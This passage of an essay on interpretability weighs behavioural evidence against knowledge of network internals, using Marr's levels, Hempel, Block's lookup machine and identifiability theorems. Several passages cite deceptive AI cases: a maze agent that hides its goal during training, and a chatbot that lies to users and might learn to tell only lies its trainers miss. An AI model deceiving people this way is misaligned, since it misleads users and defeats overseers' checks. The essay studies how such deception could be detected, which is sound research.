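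Marr (1982) separates three levels in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*, and illustrates them with a supermarket cash register.

The computational level describes what a device computes and why. A cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because of what people expect from a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the items makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr points out that these conditions define addition.

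The algorithmic level describes how the device adds, including how it represents numbers and the steps it follows. The implementation level describes its physical parts. A child using a pencil may follow the same algorithm as a cash register made of transistors, adding from right to left and carrying, although the two are physically very different.

Two machines can also compute the same thing by different algorithms. Suppose that one adds in columns and the other counts upwards:

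| | Column adder | Counting adder |
|---|---|---|
| What it computes | The sum | The sum |
| How it adds 47 and 38 | Adds 7 and 8, writes 5, carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and 1 | Starts at 47 and adds one, 38 times |
| Work for two ten-digit numbers | About ten column sums | Billions of steps |
| Answer to 47 + 38 after one slip | 75, if it loses the carry | 84, if it misses a step |

As long as both machines work, "it gives the sum" predicts every answer from either one. When a machine is faulty, its answers also depend on the algorithm it uses. A column adder that always loses the carry still gets 42 + 35 right, because that sum has nothing to carry, but a counting adder that always misses its last step gets it wrong.

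Marr says that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. He and Tomaso Poggio used this to study how the brain matches the images from the two eyes. Experiments on what people see showed that the brain does not use the first algorithm they proposed. Experiments of this kind also provided the best evidence for their second algorithm.

A theory's level depends on what the theory is about, and its evidence can come from another level, as when behaviour supports a claim about an algorithm. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) argues that well-designed sets of prompts can reveal something about a language model's algorithms as well as its capabilities. But this inference needs care. Some linguists warn that a language model may match human behaviour without processing sentences as people do, and *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) discusses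 this worry in its reply to them.

Marr also explains why the choice of representation matters. In decimal notation, it is easy to see that 1,000 is a power of ten but harder to see that 1,024 is a power of two. In binary, 1,024 is a one followed by ten zeros, and 1,000 is 1111101000. Both notations carry the same information, but they make different facts easy to read. The same problem arose in the vault example, where the reporter had to translate the predictor's information.

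Marr's levels do not quite match the contrast between behaviour and representation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, equates his computational level with behaviour. But that level also covers why a system computes what it does, which a theory that only predicts outputs can leave out. For example, a complete list of a cash register's answers would not include the reason shops want sums. For the CoinRun agent, the corresponding reason lies in the game levels it was trained on, where going right always led to the reward.

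There is no agreed number of levels. Marr (1976) counted four in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* gets five by splitting implementation into three. This disagreement does little to weaken the case for several levels, but it means that anyone defending a particular level has to show that it answers a question the others do not, rather than just cite Marr's list.

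### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues propose dividing the study of deep learning into a physics, a biology and a psychology, which they compare roughly to Marr's levels. The physics, which they call learning mechanics, is a mathematical theory of training. It treats the weights as something like an object's position and the gradient as something like a force, and is meant to predict overall quantities such as the loss. The biology is mechanistic interpretability, the search inside trained networks for features and for circuits, the groups of connected parts that compute with them. The psychology covers a model's capabilities, personality and goals.

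The match with Marr's levels is loose. His implementation level is about hardware, but learning mechanics describes how a network gets its weights, and the same equations apply on any chip. Marr's scheme has no separate level for learning, which alignment needs to account for because designers have most of their influence through training. In an interview published by Imbue, an AI company that supported the research, Daniel Kunin contrasts this with civil engineering, where an engineer designs the bridge itself. A network's designers affect the finished network only through training.

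Learning mechanics already has some practical use. One of its best-known results, a rule for changing the learning rate as networks get wider, lets engineers find a good setting on a small network and reuse it on a large one. But the rule would be equally useful for training an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things. Simon and colleagues accept this limit, saying that learning mechanics will be "too low-level" to answer important questions about meaning on its own. They also explain that interpretability remains mostly qualitative because functions that mean something to people are hard to write down in mathematics. For example, it is hard to write a formula that takes the pixels of a photograph and tells cats from dogs.

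Some researchers expect theories of training and interpretability research to help each other. Interpretability researchers often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, or that each feature is active on only a few inputs. A theory of training could show when these assumptions hold. If a feature doesn't correspond to a single direction, a probe that looks for one may miss the feature even though the network uses it. Interpretability, in turn, gives theorists specific mechanisms to explain, such as the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token in a language model's input and predicts the token that followed it. Interpretability researchers described induction heads first, and theorists have since studied how training produces them.

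In the Imbue interview, Jamie Simon defends studying every level. He says it would be very difficult to explain cognition from quantum physics alone, but impossible to explain why neurons fire without atomic physics. This is a good reason to expect the levels to be connected, but a weaker reason to expect the lowest level to help with a particular problem, since a psychiatrist can treat most patients without atomic physics.

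Critics of the programme say that learning mechanics has mostly explained things practitioners already knew, and that trial runs or much simpler models could have produced the rule for learning rates. They add that it is not meant to identify which algorithm a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it alone to audit a model. Others think the field needs a theory of data. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but it is hard to see how anyone could derive this from the loss functions of the three tasks. Simon and colleagues agree, and count such a theory as part of their project.

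These criticisms seem fair for now. They suggest that the links between the levels are much less developed than the comparison with physics, biology and psychology implies, but not that having several levels is a mistake. Biologists can trace many diseases to particular molecules, whereas nobody can yet derive from the equations of training which goal a large model will have.

### Mental states in the best theory

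Goals belong to the psychological level, and someone might doubt that anything at that level is real. Dennett answered that a goal is a pattern in behaviour. Dietrich and List go further and argue that mental states can be as real as electrons, even if all the evidence for them is behavioural.

Their argument depends on what they call a theory's ontological commitments, meaning the things that must exist if the theory is true. It has three premises:

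1. The best theories of economic decisions have preferences and beliefs among their commitments.
2. In any normal science, people should provisionally accept whatever the best theories are committed to, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.

So economists should provisionally accept preferences and beliefs as real. Physicists treated the Higgs boson similarly before anyone detected it, because the Standard Model of particle physics could not be true without it.

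Dietrich and List point out that someone could agree with Gul and Pesendorfer about evidence and still believe that preferences are real. The phrase "revealed preference" suggests that they are, because behaviour can reveal a preference only if the two are different things.

In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a dinner guest who prefers large apples is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and politely takes the medium one. If the large apple is gone, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of the apples can explain both choices, since the guest takes medium over small in one case and small over medium in the other. The guest might be following a rule of politeness, or might want the host's approval. Both explanations fit the choices at the table, but they could lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Left alone with the fruit bowl, the guest might take the largest apple if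 they only wanted approval, but not if they were sticking to the rule.

Dietrich and List say that there can be a fact about which explanation is right, because the two describe different processes in the guest. But like Gul and Pesendorfer, they reject the attempt to reduce economics to neuroscience. What makes a state a belief or preference depends partly on the role it plays for the person who has it, and they regard such states as higher-level than the underlying brain processes.

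*Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* objects that defining a mental state by its role between what a person perceives and what the person does removes the difference from behaviourism, because a hypothesis about the state becomes a hypothesis about how the person would respond to various inputs. The two explanations of the polite guest would then differ only in what they predict about other occasions. Dietrich and List can answer that the explanations also differ about the steps between perception and action. That answer seems right, but it turns the dispute into one about algorithms, where evidence from inside the system is relevant.

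For AI, their argument supports provisionally treating a goal as real when the best theory of a system's behaviour needs one. It does not show that the network contains a represented goal, because something less tidy could play the same role. The acceptance has to be provisional because someone can follow the method correctly and still be wrong about the system. During training, for example, the simplest good theory of the deceptive maze agent would be that it wants to reach doors, which is false.

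### When the levels disagree

The usual practical advice is to combine methods. Reis and La Cava (2025), in *Towards Integrated Alignment*, describe a field split between researchers who study models' inputs and outputs and researchers who study their internals. Behavioural methods directly measure what people care about and work on models with private weights, but they may miss deception. Representational methods can look for deception inside the model, but they are mostly limited to concepts researchers already know about and become much harder to apply thoroughly as models grow. Reis and La Cava recommend using methods that fail in different ways, especially when one method aligns a model and another checks it.

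Suppose, for illustration, that behavioural tests and checks of a model's activations each miss 10 per cent of misaligned models. If their misses are independent, using both methods leaves only 1 per cent undetected, but if they miss the same models, 10 per cent still go undetected. The benefit of combining them therefore depends on how much their failures overlap, and the failures of different methods can still overlap.

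A more basic objection is that the advice to use every level does not settle some practical decisions. Suppose that a model passes every behavioural test, but a probe suggests that it represents some of its answers as false. The advice does not help a laboratory decide whether to release the model. Nor does it help a laboratory choose between more tests and a study of the activations when it can afford only one.

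Some disagreements between levels are only apparent. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that symbols and rules could correctly describe the problem people solve when they think, even if something more like a neural network solves it and follows the rules only approximately. In the same way, "it adds" can be a good description of a machine that fails to carry a digit once in a million sums. This way of reconciling the levels is less useful for safety, where rare failures matter so much.

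The view that we need several levels of theory becomes testable when it includes claims about how one level helps with another. Marr, for example, claims that people will understand an algorithm more readily by studying the problem it solves than by examining the mechanism. To test this, researchers could give two teams the same trained network and tell only one of them what task it was trained for. If that team did no better at working out the algorithm, the result would count against Marr's claim.

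Researchers could test learning mechanics in a similar way. Theorists would predict from the data and the training method which features a network will learn, and interpretability researchers would then identify the network's features without knowing the prediction. To test the link between internals and goals, researchers could find a mechanism that seems to encode the maze agent's goal, alter it, and see whether the agent's choices change as predicted in mazes they had not used to find the mechanism.

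The most important claim in the dispute is that knowing a model's internals improves predictions of its behaviour. To test this, two forecasters could predict what a model does on unfamiliar inputs. Both would have its training data and a record of its outputs, but only one would have its activations. If the activations made no difference, the case for a separate level of representation would be much weaker, at least for prediction. A fair test would also have to vary the length of the record, because activations might help when the record is short but add nothing when it is complete.

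## Whether a complete record of inputs and outputs would make internals redundant

Imagine that someone does have a complete record: a table with a row for every possible input to a model, showing what the model would output. For a language model, the row for each prompt would list the probability of every possible next token. A reader could follow any conversation by adding a token and looking up the new, longer prompt. With such a table, there seems to be no reason to look at the model's activations. This conclusion depends on three premises:

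1. People could learn whatever they need to know about the model's behaviour from the table.
2. The table covers everything the model will ever do.
3. Two systems with the same table do not differ in any way that matters for safety.

### Too many rows to read

A complete record would need a row for each of the roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. A computer that had read a billion rows a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10²⁷ of them. Even someone who could look up any row instantly would need to know which rows to look up. For example, whether the model ever lies to its users depends on an enormous number of rows.

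So people could only use a summary of the table. The network itself is one such summary. Ten billion 16-bit weights take up 20 gigabytes, and a computer can use them to produce any row. But people can't tell which rows are dangerous just by having the weights. A useful summary has to be a theory, short enough for people to reason with and right about rows that nobody has looked up. The question is then whether a good theory would have to mention anything between the input and the output.

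In *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (1958), the philosopher Carl Hempel asks the same question about theoretical terms in science. On the simplest explanation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013), these are terms for things that nobody can observe, such as electrons. Hempel starts with a case where the term is easy to remove. "Wood floats on water and iron sinks" is a poor law, because some kinds of wood sink and a hollow iron ball can float. It is better to say that a solid floats if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's. But specific gravity is weight divided by volume, so we could state the law using those two measurements and drop the term. Hempel asks whether scientists could always replace theoretical terms in this way.

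The dilemma in his title is an argument that a theory's terms are unnecessary. If they do their job, they connect some observable things with others, which a law could do directly, and if they don't, nobody needs them. Gul and Pesendorfer's argument about brain data has the same form.

Hempel found this reasoning in behaviourist psychology. B. F. Skinner described a chain of three links: an event outside the animal, a state inside it, and the animal's response. He thought that if each link determines the next, psychologists could save effort by "examining the third link as a function of the first". In a neural network, the activations are the middle link, and the table of inputs and outputs is the function Skinner wanted.

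A theorem by the logician William Craig makes the dilemma harder to dismiss. As Hempel explains, a mechanical procedure can turn almost any theory into another with the same observable consequences and no theoretical terms. The procedure works wherever we draw the line between observational and theoretical terms, so it doesn't matter that researchers can record activations but cannot see electrons. However, the new theory has infinitely many axioms, because the procedure turns every observable consequence into an axiom in one form or another. Craig himself said that these axioms "fail to simplify or to provide genuine insight", so they are hardly better than the table as a summary.

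Hempel's main reply is that scientists also use theories to draw conclusions that are probable rather than certain. In his example, a theory lists five symptoms of white phosphorus: it smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, in vegetable oils and in ether, and burns the skin. Under the theory, white phosphorus also has an ignition temperature of 30 °C, and anything with that ignition temperature bursts into flame in warmer air. But the theory does not imply that a sample with all five symptoms is white phosphorus. So no observation of a sample logically implies any other, and Craig's procedure produces a theory with no empirical content. A chemist who finds all five symptoms can still reasonably conclude that the sample is probably white phosphorus, and predict that it will catch fire on a hot day.

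Philosophers later disputed how much this example proves. Someone could leave out phosphorus and state a rule that mentions only observable things, such as that anything with the five symptoms will probably catch fire above 30 °C. But the chemist may never have seen such a sample burn, and believes the rule because of the theory about phosphorus. I think the example shows that people may need a theoretical term to find a rule, even if they could state the rule without it.

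Hempel later had doubts about the picture of theories behind his paper, in which a theory consists of axioms and sentences that link them to observation. Lutz's *On Hempel on Hempel* quotes him as calling it misleading in several respects, though "not strictly untenable". The phosphorus example requires much less than that picture, only a term that has known symptoms and no complete definition.

If someone could consult every row of the table at once, they would have nothing left to infer, and Hempel's reply would have no force. But testers have only ever seen a tiny fraction of the rows. Suppose that a chatbot has wrongly agreed with users about a mushroom, a tax rule and the dose of a medicine. A tester who attributes this to a habit of agreeing will expect it to agree with a user's dangerous plan for wiring a house. The term "habit of agreeing", like "white phosphorus", lets someone predict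 unobserved cases from observed ones.

However, this term does not name any activations, and many different mechanisms could produce the habit. Hempel's argument supports including unobserved states in a theory of behaviour, but it does not show that each of them corresponds to something a researcher could find in the network. A method from the philosopher Frank Ramsey leaves the mechanism open. It replaces the name "white phosphorus" with the claim that there is some property such that anything with it smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine and so on. Hempel objects that this still asserts that something hidden exists. Similarly, a theory on which the chatbot has some unnamed internal state that makes it agree is not purely about inputs and outputs.

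There is also a practical reason to expect internal variables in a good summary. Hempel reports an argument by the psychologists Edward Tolman and Kenneth Spence that the function from stimulus to response may be too complicated to grasp all at once, so that people could discover it only by breaking it into simpler steps. A trained network already computes its function in steps, and it has to use the same steps for a great many rows, because 20 gigabytes cannot hold 10⁴⁷⁰ separate answers. Its steps might therefore be a good guide to the table, though people might find them no easier to understand than the rows.

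### The same table after more training

The table describes a model whose weights stay the same, but developers often train a model further after testing it, to teach it a new task or correct a fault. Two models with the same table can respond very differently to the same training.

The simplest example is a network with two weights. It multiplies its input x by w₁ to get a single activation, then multiplies this by w₂, so its output is w₂·w₁·x. In one such network both weights are 1, and in another w₁ is 0.1 and w₂ is 10. The weights multiply to 1 in both networks, so both return every input unchanged and their tables are identical.

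Now suppose we train both networks for one step on one example, where x = 1 and the target is 2. The loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.01. Both networks output 1, so the error (output minus target) is −1. The gradient for each weight is the error times x times the other weight, and training moves each weight in the opposite direction. Each weight therefore grows by 0.01 times the other one:

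| | Balanced network | Unbalanced network |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ and w₂ before | 1 and 1 | 0.1 and 10 |
| Output for x = 1 before | 1 | 1 |
| New w₁ | 1 + 0.01 × 1 = 1.01 | 0.1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.2 |
| New w₂ | 1 + 0.01 × 1 = 1.01 | 10 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 10.001 |
| Output for x = 1 after | about 1.02 | about 2.00 |

The same step barely changes the first network and takes the second all the way to the target. Multiplying out the new weights shows why:

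new output = 1 + 0.01(w₁² + w₂²) + 0.0001

The table determines the product of the weights, which is 1 in both networks. The effect of training depends on the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 in the balanced network and 100.01 in the unbalanced one. A network with weights of 0.01 and 100 would give the same table, but after the same training step it would output about 101.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that, under mild conditions, even unlimited black-box access to a model is not enough to certify that it will still avoid forbidden outputs after a single gradient update. They leave open whether ordinary training produces models this fragile. The theorem therefore limits what behavioural tests can guarantee, but it gives no reason to think that most models that pass such tests would produce forbidden outputs after an update.

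The table therefore does not cover everything a model will do if someone trains it further. This is a good argument for white-box access, but a weaker one for a representation-level theory. To predict what the two small networks would do, we needed to know how large their weights were, not what the activation between those weights represented.

A network's response to changes in its weights may still be connected with how it represents its inputs. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied larger networks of the same kind, with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity between them. Very different hidden representations can give the same outputs in these networks. But if the outputs must also change little when random noise is added to the weights, far fewer representations are possible, and the hidden layer has to reflect the structure of the task. Their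 simulations showed the same tendency in nonlinear networks. In the two-weight example, equal amounts of noise in both weights would disturb the unbalanced network's output about seven times as much as the balanced network's. So robustness to noise can be evidence about representations, though testing for it requires changing the weights.

### A machine that talks from a table

Could two systems with the same table of inputs and outputs still differ in a way that matters if neither is ever trained again? In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Its programmers first list every conversation that people could type in an hour, keeping only those in which one side's replies are all sensible. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and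 prints the next sentence. When the user answers, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

If the programmers have done their work properly, the machine will reply sensibly to anything for an hour. But Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any wit in its replies is the programmers' own. He compares it with a two-way radio, which also produces sensible replies, but with an intelligent person at the other end who hears the questions. The machine's programmers finished before the conversation began, so the machine itself has the ability to reply sensibly to whatever the user types. Block concludes that intelligence must depend partly on how a system produces its replies, and not only on this ability.

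Further tests would expose many cases of borrowed intelligence. Block describes a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He looks brilliant, but if one of them left, he would not know what to play. Block's machine would not fail this way during the hour-long test, because all its replies are already stored.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block considers an estimate that it would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he is attacking a definition of intelligence, so the machine only has to be logically possible. This is a reasonable answer for a philosopher, but a safety engineer will never encounter the machine and may not care about it. Block also considers a definition of intelligence that excludes the machine by ruling out systems that rely on exponentially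 growing searches, and he points out that this is already a condition on internal processing. An engineer who says that a real chatbot is too small to be a lookup table is likewise relying on a fact about the chatbot's internals.

We can ask the same question about deception. Suppose that someone copies the entire table of the deceptive chatbot in the mushroom example into a machine like Block's. A user uploads the photograph and says that the mushroom is obviously edible. The machine finds the right row and prints that the mushroom is edible. No step concerns what the user will believe, so the machine does not carry out any deceptive computation. The chatbot did that when it produced the answers for the table. We might still say that the machine deceives people, but only in the sense that a forged banknote does.

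The distinction makes no difference to someone who eats the mushroom. A laboratory should refuse to release the machine for the same reasons it should refuse to release the chatbot. Describing the machine as something that "deceives" even helps a tester predict what it will do. If the tester knows that its answers came from a system that chose them to mislead people, they can expect more false answers wherever those would serve the same purpose. So as long as nobody changes either system, the premise that only the table matters for safety seems right.

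The difference between the machine and the chatbot matters when an engineer tries to repair them. Correcting the machine's row about the mushroom leaves every other row as it was, but training the chatbot to answer correctly about the mushroom may change its other answers too. It might become more honest in general, or it might learn to tell only the lies that its trainers cannot catch. Knowing how the chatbot selects its answers would help predict which will happen. This gives safety researchers a reason to care about deceptive computation, though the reason is still that it helps them predict future outputs.

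### Counting updates as inputs

Someone who thinks behaviour is enough can reply that training data also comes from outside the model, so it should count as input. The table would then need a row for every series of updates followed by a prompt, such as "one training step towards 2, then x = 1". In that row, the balanced network outputs 1.02 and the unbalanced network outputs 2.00, so their tables now differ. The chatbot and the lookup machine would also give different outputs after an attempt to correct them. With this definition of input, two systems with the same table would keep behaving the same way under any training the table includes.

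Memory can be easier to include. If a chatbot keeps notes about its users and adds them to later prompts, the notes are already part of the input, so the original table has rows for them.

This reply successfully defends the claim that only behaviour matters, but it requires large concessions. The first is that the table becomes far larger. One update on a text of 100 tokens, followed by a prompt of 100 tokens, gives about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible rows, and each further update of that length multiplies the number by 10⁴⁷⁰. People would therefore depend even more on a summary of the table.

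The summary would also have to include some information about the model's state. For the original table of the two small networks, "the output equals the input" is a complete summary. For the larger table, we also need w₁² + w₂² or an equivalent quantity. A tester could estimate this quantity from a single training step without seeing the weights, and might call it the network's responsiveness. The evidence would still be behavioural, but the theory would now include a variable that describes the network itself.

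Block suggests that behaviourists make a similar concession and define intelligence as a capacity rather than a disposition. He describes a disposition as a list of outputs for various inputs, and a capacity as a list that also specifies an internal state for each entry. A paralysed person, for instance, has the capacity to answer a question but no disposition to do so. Block admits that some readers will think anyone who accepts this definition is no longer a behaviourist.

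The psychologist Clark Hull had another reason for including internal states, which Hempel discusses. An animal's response today may depend on training from long ago, and a law that connects the two directly treats a past event as the cause of a present one. Hull preferred to say that the training left the animal with a certain "habit strength", which it still has when it responds. Hempel finds this reason a little metaphysical but sees a practical point in it, since laws connecting events separated by a gap in time have usually had narrow scope and many exceptions. Internal states have a further advantage in the case of AI, because different training histories can leave a model in the same state. A theory about that state can treat those histories as one case, whereas the table has to list each one separately.

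Testers who know which update is coming can train a copy of the model, test the copy, and decide whether to release it, all without a theory of what the model represents. This helps less with a model that keeps learning from its users, because nobody knows in advance what those users will teach it.

It is also unclear how far the new definition of input should extend. A researcher can change a single weight directly as well as through training. Adding 0.01 to w₁ raises the balanced network's output for x = 1 by 0.01 and the unbalanced network's by 0.1, which reveals that w₂ is 1 in the first and 10 in the second. If interventions like this count as inputs, anyone with the complete table for one of these networks could work out its weights. They would not need to look inside the network, but only because the table would already describe its internals.

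## How far behaviour fixes what is inside a network

Even the ordinary table, with no rows for updates or interventions, contains some information about a system's internals, and for a few kinds of system it determines them almost completely. Mathematicians call the internals identifiable if only one possibility fits the evidence, apart from harmless relabelling such as listing the same units in a different order. Every identifiability result depends on assumptions about what the system could be, and it is often unclear whether real networks satisfy those assumptions.

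### The smallest machine with a given behaviour

The best case for inferring internal states from behaviour is a finite machine, which has a limited number of states and moves between them as it reads one symbol at a time. A parity checker, for example, reads a string of zeros and ones. After each symbol it outputs 0 if the number of ones so far is even and 1 if it is odd. It needs two states, Even and Odd, and switches between them only when it reads a one.

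Someone who had only the table could work out these states by taking two strings the machine might already have read and comparing its outputs when the same symbols follow each. The outputs after 11 and after 0 agree whatever comes next, so a machine can treat these two strings alike. The outputs after 1 and after 11 differ, so the machine must be in a different state after each. Sorting every string this way gives two groups, and any machine with this behaviour needs at least one state for each group. If it has exactly one for each, the table also determines which state each symbol leads to from each state. The smallest machine is therefore unique, except for the names of its states. Edward Moore published a version of this result in 1956, and John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved a closely related theorem soon afterwards.

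A larger machine can have the same behaviour. This one counts ones in fours:

| State | Output | Next state after a 0 | Next state after a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | A | B |
| B | 1 | B | C |
| C | 0 | C | D |
| D | 1 | D | A |

If it starts in A, its outputs match the parity checker's on every string. But it is in C after 11 and in A after 1111, so its state also shows whether the number of ones is divisible by four. This information affects the machine's next state but never its output. It is a very simple analogue of latent knowledge, and someone with the complete table could not detect it.

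The size of the machine matters even more if the record is finite. Outputs for all strings of up to ten symbols cannot rule out a machine that computes parity for those strings and outputs 1 for every longer one, but such a machine needs extra states to keep count. If two machines with at most n states each behave differently, their outputs differ on some string of at most 2n − 2 symbols. If a machine has six states or fewer, the ten-symbol record therefore determines its behaviour on strings of every length.

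### Recovering the weights of a tanh network

In 1992 Héctor Sussmann proved a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer. With a single output, such a network computes

f(x) = s + a₁ tanh(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₙ tanh(wₙ·x + bₙ)

Here tanh is a smooth S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. Hidden unit i has incoming weights wᵢ, a constant bᵢ called its bias, and an outgoing weight aᵢ, and s is one more constant. Sussmann showed that if two of these networks give the same output on every input and neither has a redundant unit, they have the same number of units and the same weights and biases, except that the units may be in a different order and some may have the signs of all their weights and biases flipped. The signs can flip because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so 2 tanh(3x + 1) is the same function as −2 tanh(−3x − 1). A network with three units has 48 equivalent settings (six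 orders times eight choices of sign), all of which describe the same computation.

Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues state the exact conditions in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026). Each unit must respond to the input and contribute to the output, and no two units may have the same incoming weights and bias, or exactly opposite ones. If a network breaks one of these conditions, removing a unit or merging two can leave every output unchanged. So this theorem, too, is about the smallest system with a given behaviour. In 1994 Charles Fefferman extended the result to several hidden layers, for weights that avoid certain exceptional values. Among other things, he required that no weight or bias is exactly zero and that no two units in a layer have biases with the same absolute value.

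Bioli and colleagues point out that, for one hidden layer, the two networks only need to agree exactly throughout some small region of inputs, because tanh is so smooth that a network's outputs in one region determine its outputs everywhere else. In principle, then, a network's behaviour on familiar inputs could reveal both its internals and its behaviour out of distribution.

Nobody can use the theorem in this way, because it requires exact outputs at infinitely many inputs. Consider the network

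1000 tanh(x + 0.000001) − 1000 tanh(x)

Its output never exceeds 0.001, so a tester who measures to two decimal places could not distinguish it from a network whose weights are all zero. Bioli and colleagues prove that weights cannot grow without bound like this when networks come closer and closer to the outputs of a network of the same size with no redundant units. Their weights must also approach that network's weights, up to order and sign. But the theorem gives no threshold for how close the outputs have to be.

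Large trained networks fail to meet the conditions in several ways. Many use the ReLU rule, which replaces negative sums with zero, instead of tanh. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Some uniqueness theorems allow for this rescaling, but they have their own exceptions. A language model's inputs are also tokens, so a tester cannot vary them continuously across a region.

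Large networks may also have redundant units. In *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, Farrugia-Roberts (2023) points out that training may favour functions that need fewer units than the network has, even though weights drawn at random would almost never satisfy the exact equalities that make a unit redundant. When some units are redundant, the weight settings that compute the same function form continuous families. For example, two units can compute 2 tanh(x) as a·tanh(x) + (2 − a)·tanh(x) for any value of a. Farrugia-Roberts proves that if half the units would be enough, a path of at most seven straight segments connects any two equivalent settings, and the network computes the same function everywhere along it.

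### The last layer of a language model

Behaviour can still reveal something about a language model, at least in its last hidden layer. The model turns a prompt x into a vector f(x) and has another vector g(y) for each token y. It then gives y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, start from a known theorem about two models of this kind with vectors of the same length. If the models give identical probabilities for every prompt, and their vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, then

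f(x) = A f′(x)

where f′ belongs to the second model and A is an invertible matrix that is the same for every prompt. The variety condition is easy to meet. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has about 50,000 tokens, while its vectors have only around a thousand numbers each.

This result is useful to anyone who relies on behaviour, because if a linear probe can read a property from one model's last layer, a suitably adjusted probe can read it from the other's.

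However, the result does not hold for probabilities that are only nearly identical. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models whose outputs become increasingly alike while their hidden vectors stay unrelated. They measure the difference in outputs by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical. In one simulation the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the similarity of the hidden vectors, on a scale where 1 means linearly equivalent, never rose above 0.001. This can happen because a confident model gives tiny probabilities to every answer except the most likely one. Differences among those tiny probabilities hardly affect the divergence, but they contain most of the information about the arrangement of the model's hidden vectors.

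Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One network placed trucks between cars and ships, and another placed them between cars and horses, although their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18. The two networks' probabilities were not close, so this example shows only that equal performance is weak evidence of similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability as an open problem for layers before the last, where a model does most of its processing.

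### Different hidden vectors with the same outputs

The linear networks that Braun and colleagues study illustrate the difficulty with earlier layers. These networks compute W₂W₁x, where the matrix W₁ turns the input x into a hidden vector and W₂ turns the hidden vector into the output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ gives a network that computes W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x. Since Q⁻¹ undoes Q, every output stays the same, but the hidden vector changes from W₁x to QW₁x.

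Suppose a network has two possible inputs, (1, 0) for a cat and (0, 1) for a truck, and that W₁ and W₂ both leave their inputs unchanged. Let Q be the matrix with rows (1, 0.9) and (0, 0.44). The new output matrix, Q⁻¹, has rows (1, −2.045) and (0, 2.273), to three decimal places.

| | Original network | Changed network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden vector for the cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Hidden vector for the truck | (0, 1) | (0.9, 0.44) |
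| Cosine similarity of the two | 0 | about 0.90 |
| Output for the cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Output for the truck | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Here it is 0.9 divided by the length of (0.9, 0.44). That length is almost exactly 1, so the similarity is about 0.9. For the truck, the changed network's first output is 0.9 − 2.045 × 0.44, or about 0, and its second is 2.273 × 0.44, or about 1. The changed network classifies cats and trucks just as well as the original does, although a researcher who looked only at the hidden vectors might conclude that it hardly distinguishes them.

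Whether these two networks have different representations depends on how we compare them. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, distinguish measures of functional similarity, which compare outputs, from measures of representational similarity, which compare activations on the same inputs. Each representational measure ignores certain changes to the activations. Some ignore every invertible linear change, because the next layer could undo it, so they would treat the two networks as identical. Others ignore only rotations, reflections and changes of overall scale, so they would detect a large difference. Klabunde and colleagues report two objections to the first group: that training is sensitive to linear changes in the activations, and that when a layer has more units than there are test inputs, these measures can treat almost any two sets of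 activations as equivalent.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, explain the choice in terms of what an observer can do with the activations. Two representations may look different to an observer who can only rotate them but the same to one who can apply any linear map. Stitching is a more direct comparison that connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small adapter. In the example with the cat and the truck, Q⁻¹ is a perfect adapter.

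Successful stitching shows that the first network has the information the second needs for the task, but not that the two contain the same information. In the two parity machines, an adapter can turn A and C into Even, or Even into A, and the outputs will still be right. But no adapter can recover from Even whether the number of ones is divisible by four. Almudévar and Ortega prove more generally that two representations with the same information about the input also have the same information about any task computed from it, but that two with the same information about a task can differ in their information about the input.

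The parity machines seem more worrying for alignment. Changing Q only rearranges information, and researchers can train a new probe to find it. The larger parity machine has information that the smaller one lacks, but researchers can't tell this from the machines' outputs.

### Small weights and resistance to noise

If many hidden representations fit the same behaviour, further assumptions might narrow the choice. Braun and colleagues sort the weights that fit a linear network's training data as well as possible into four overlapping classes. The table gives sizes as sums of squares.

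| Class of solution | What else it minimises | Do the data fix the similarities between hidden vectors? | Noise it resists best |
|---|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | No | None in particular |
| Least-squares | The size of the combined matrix W₂W₁ | No | Noise in the inputs |
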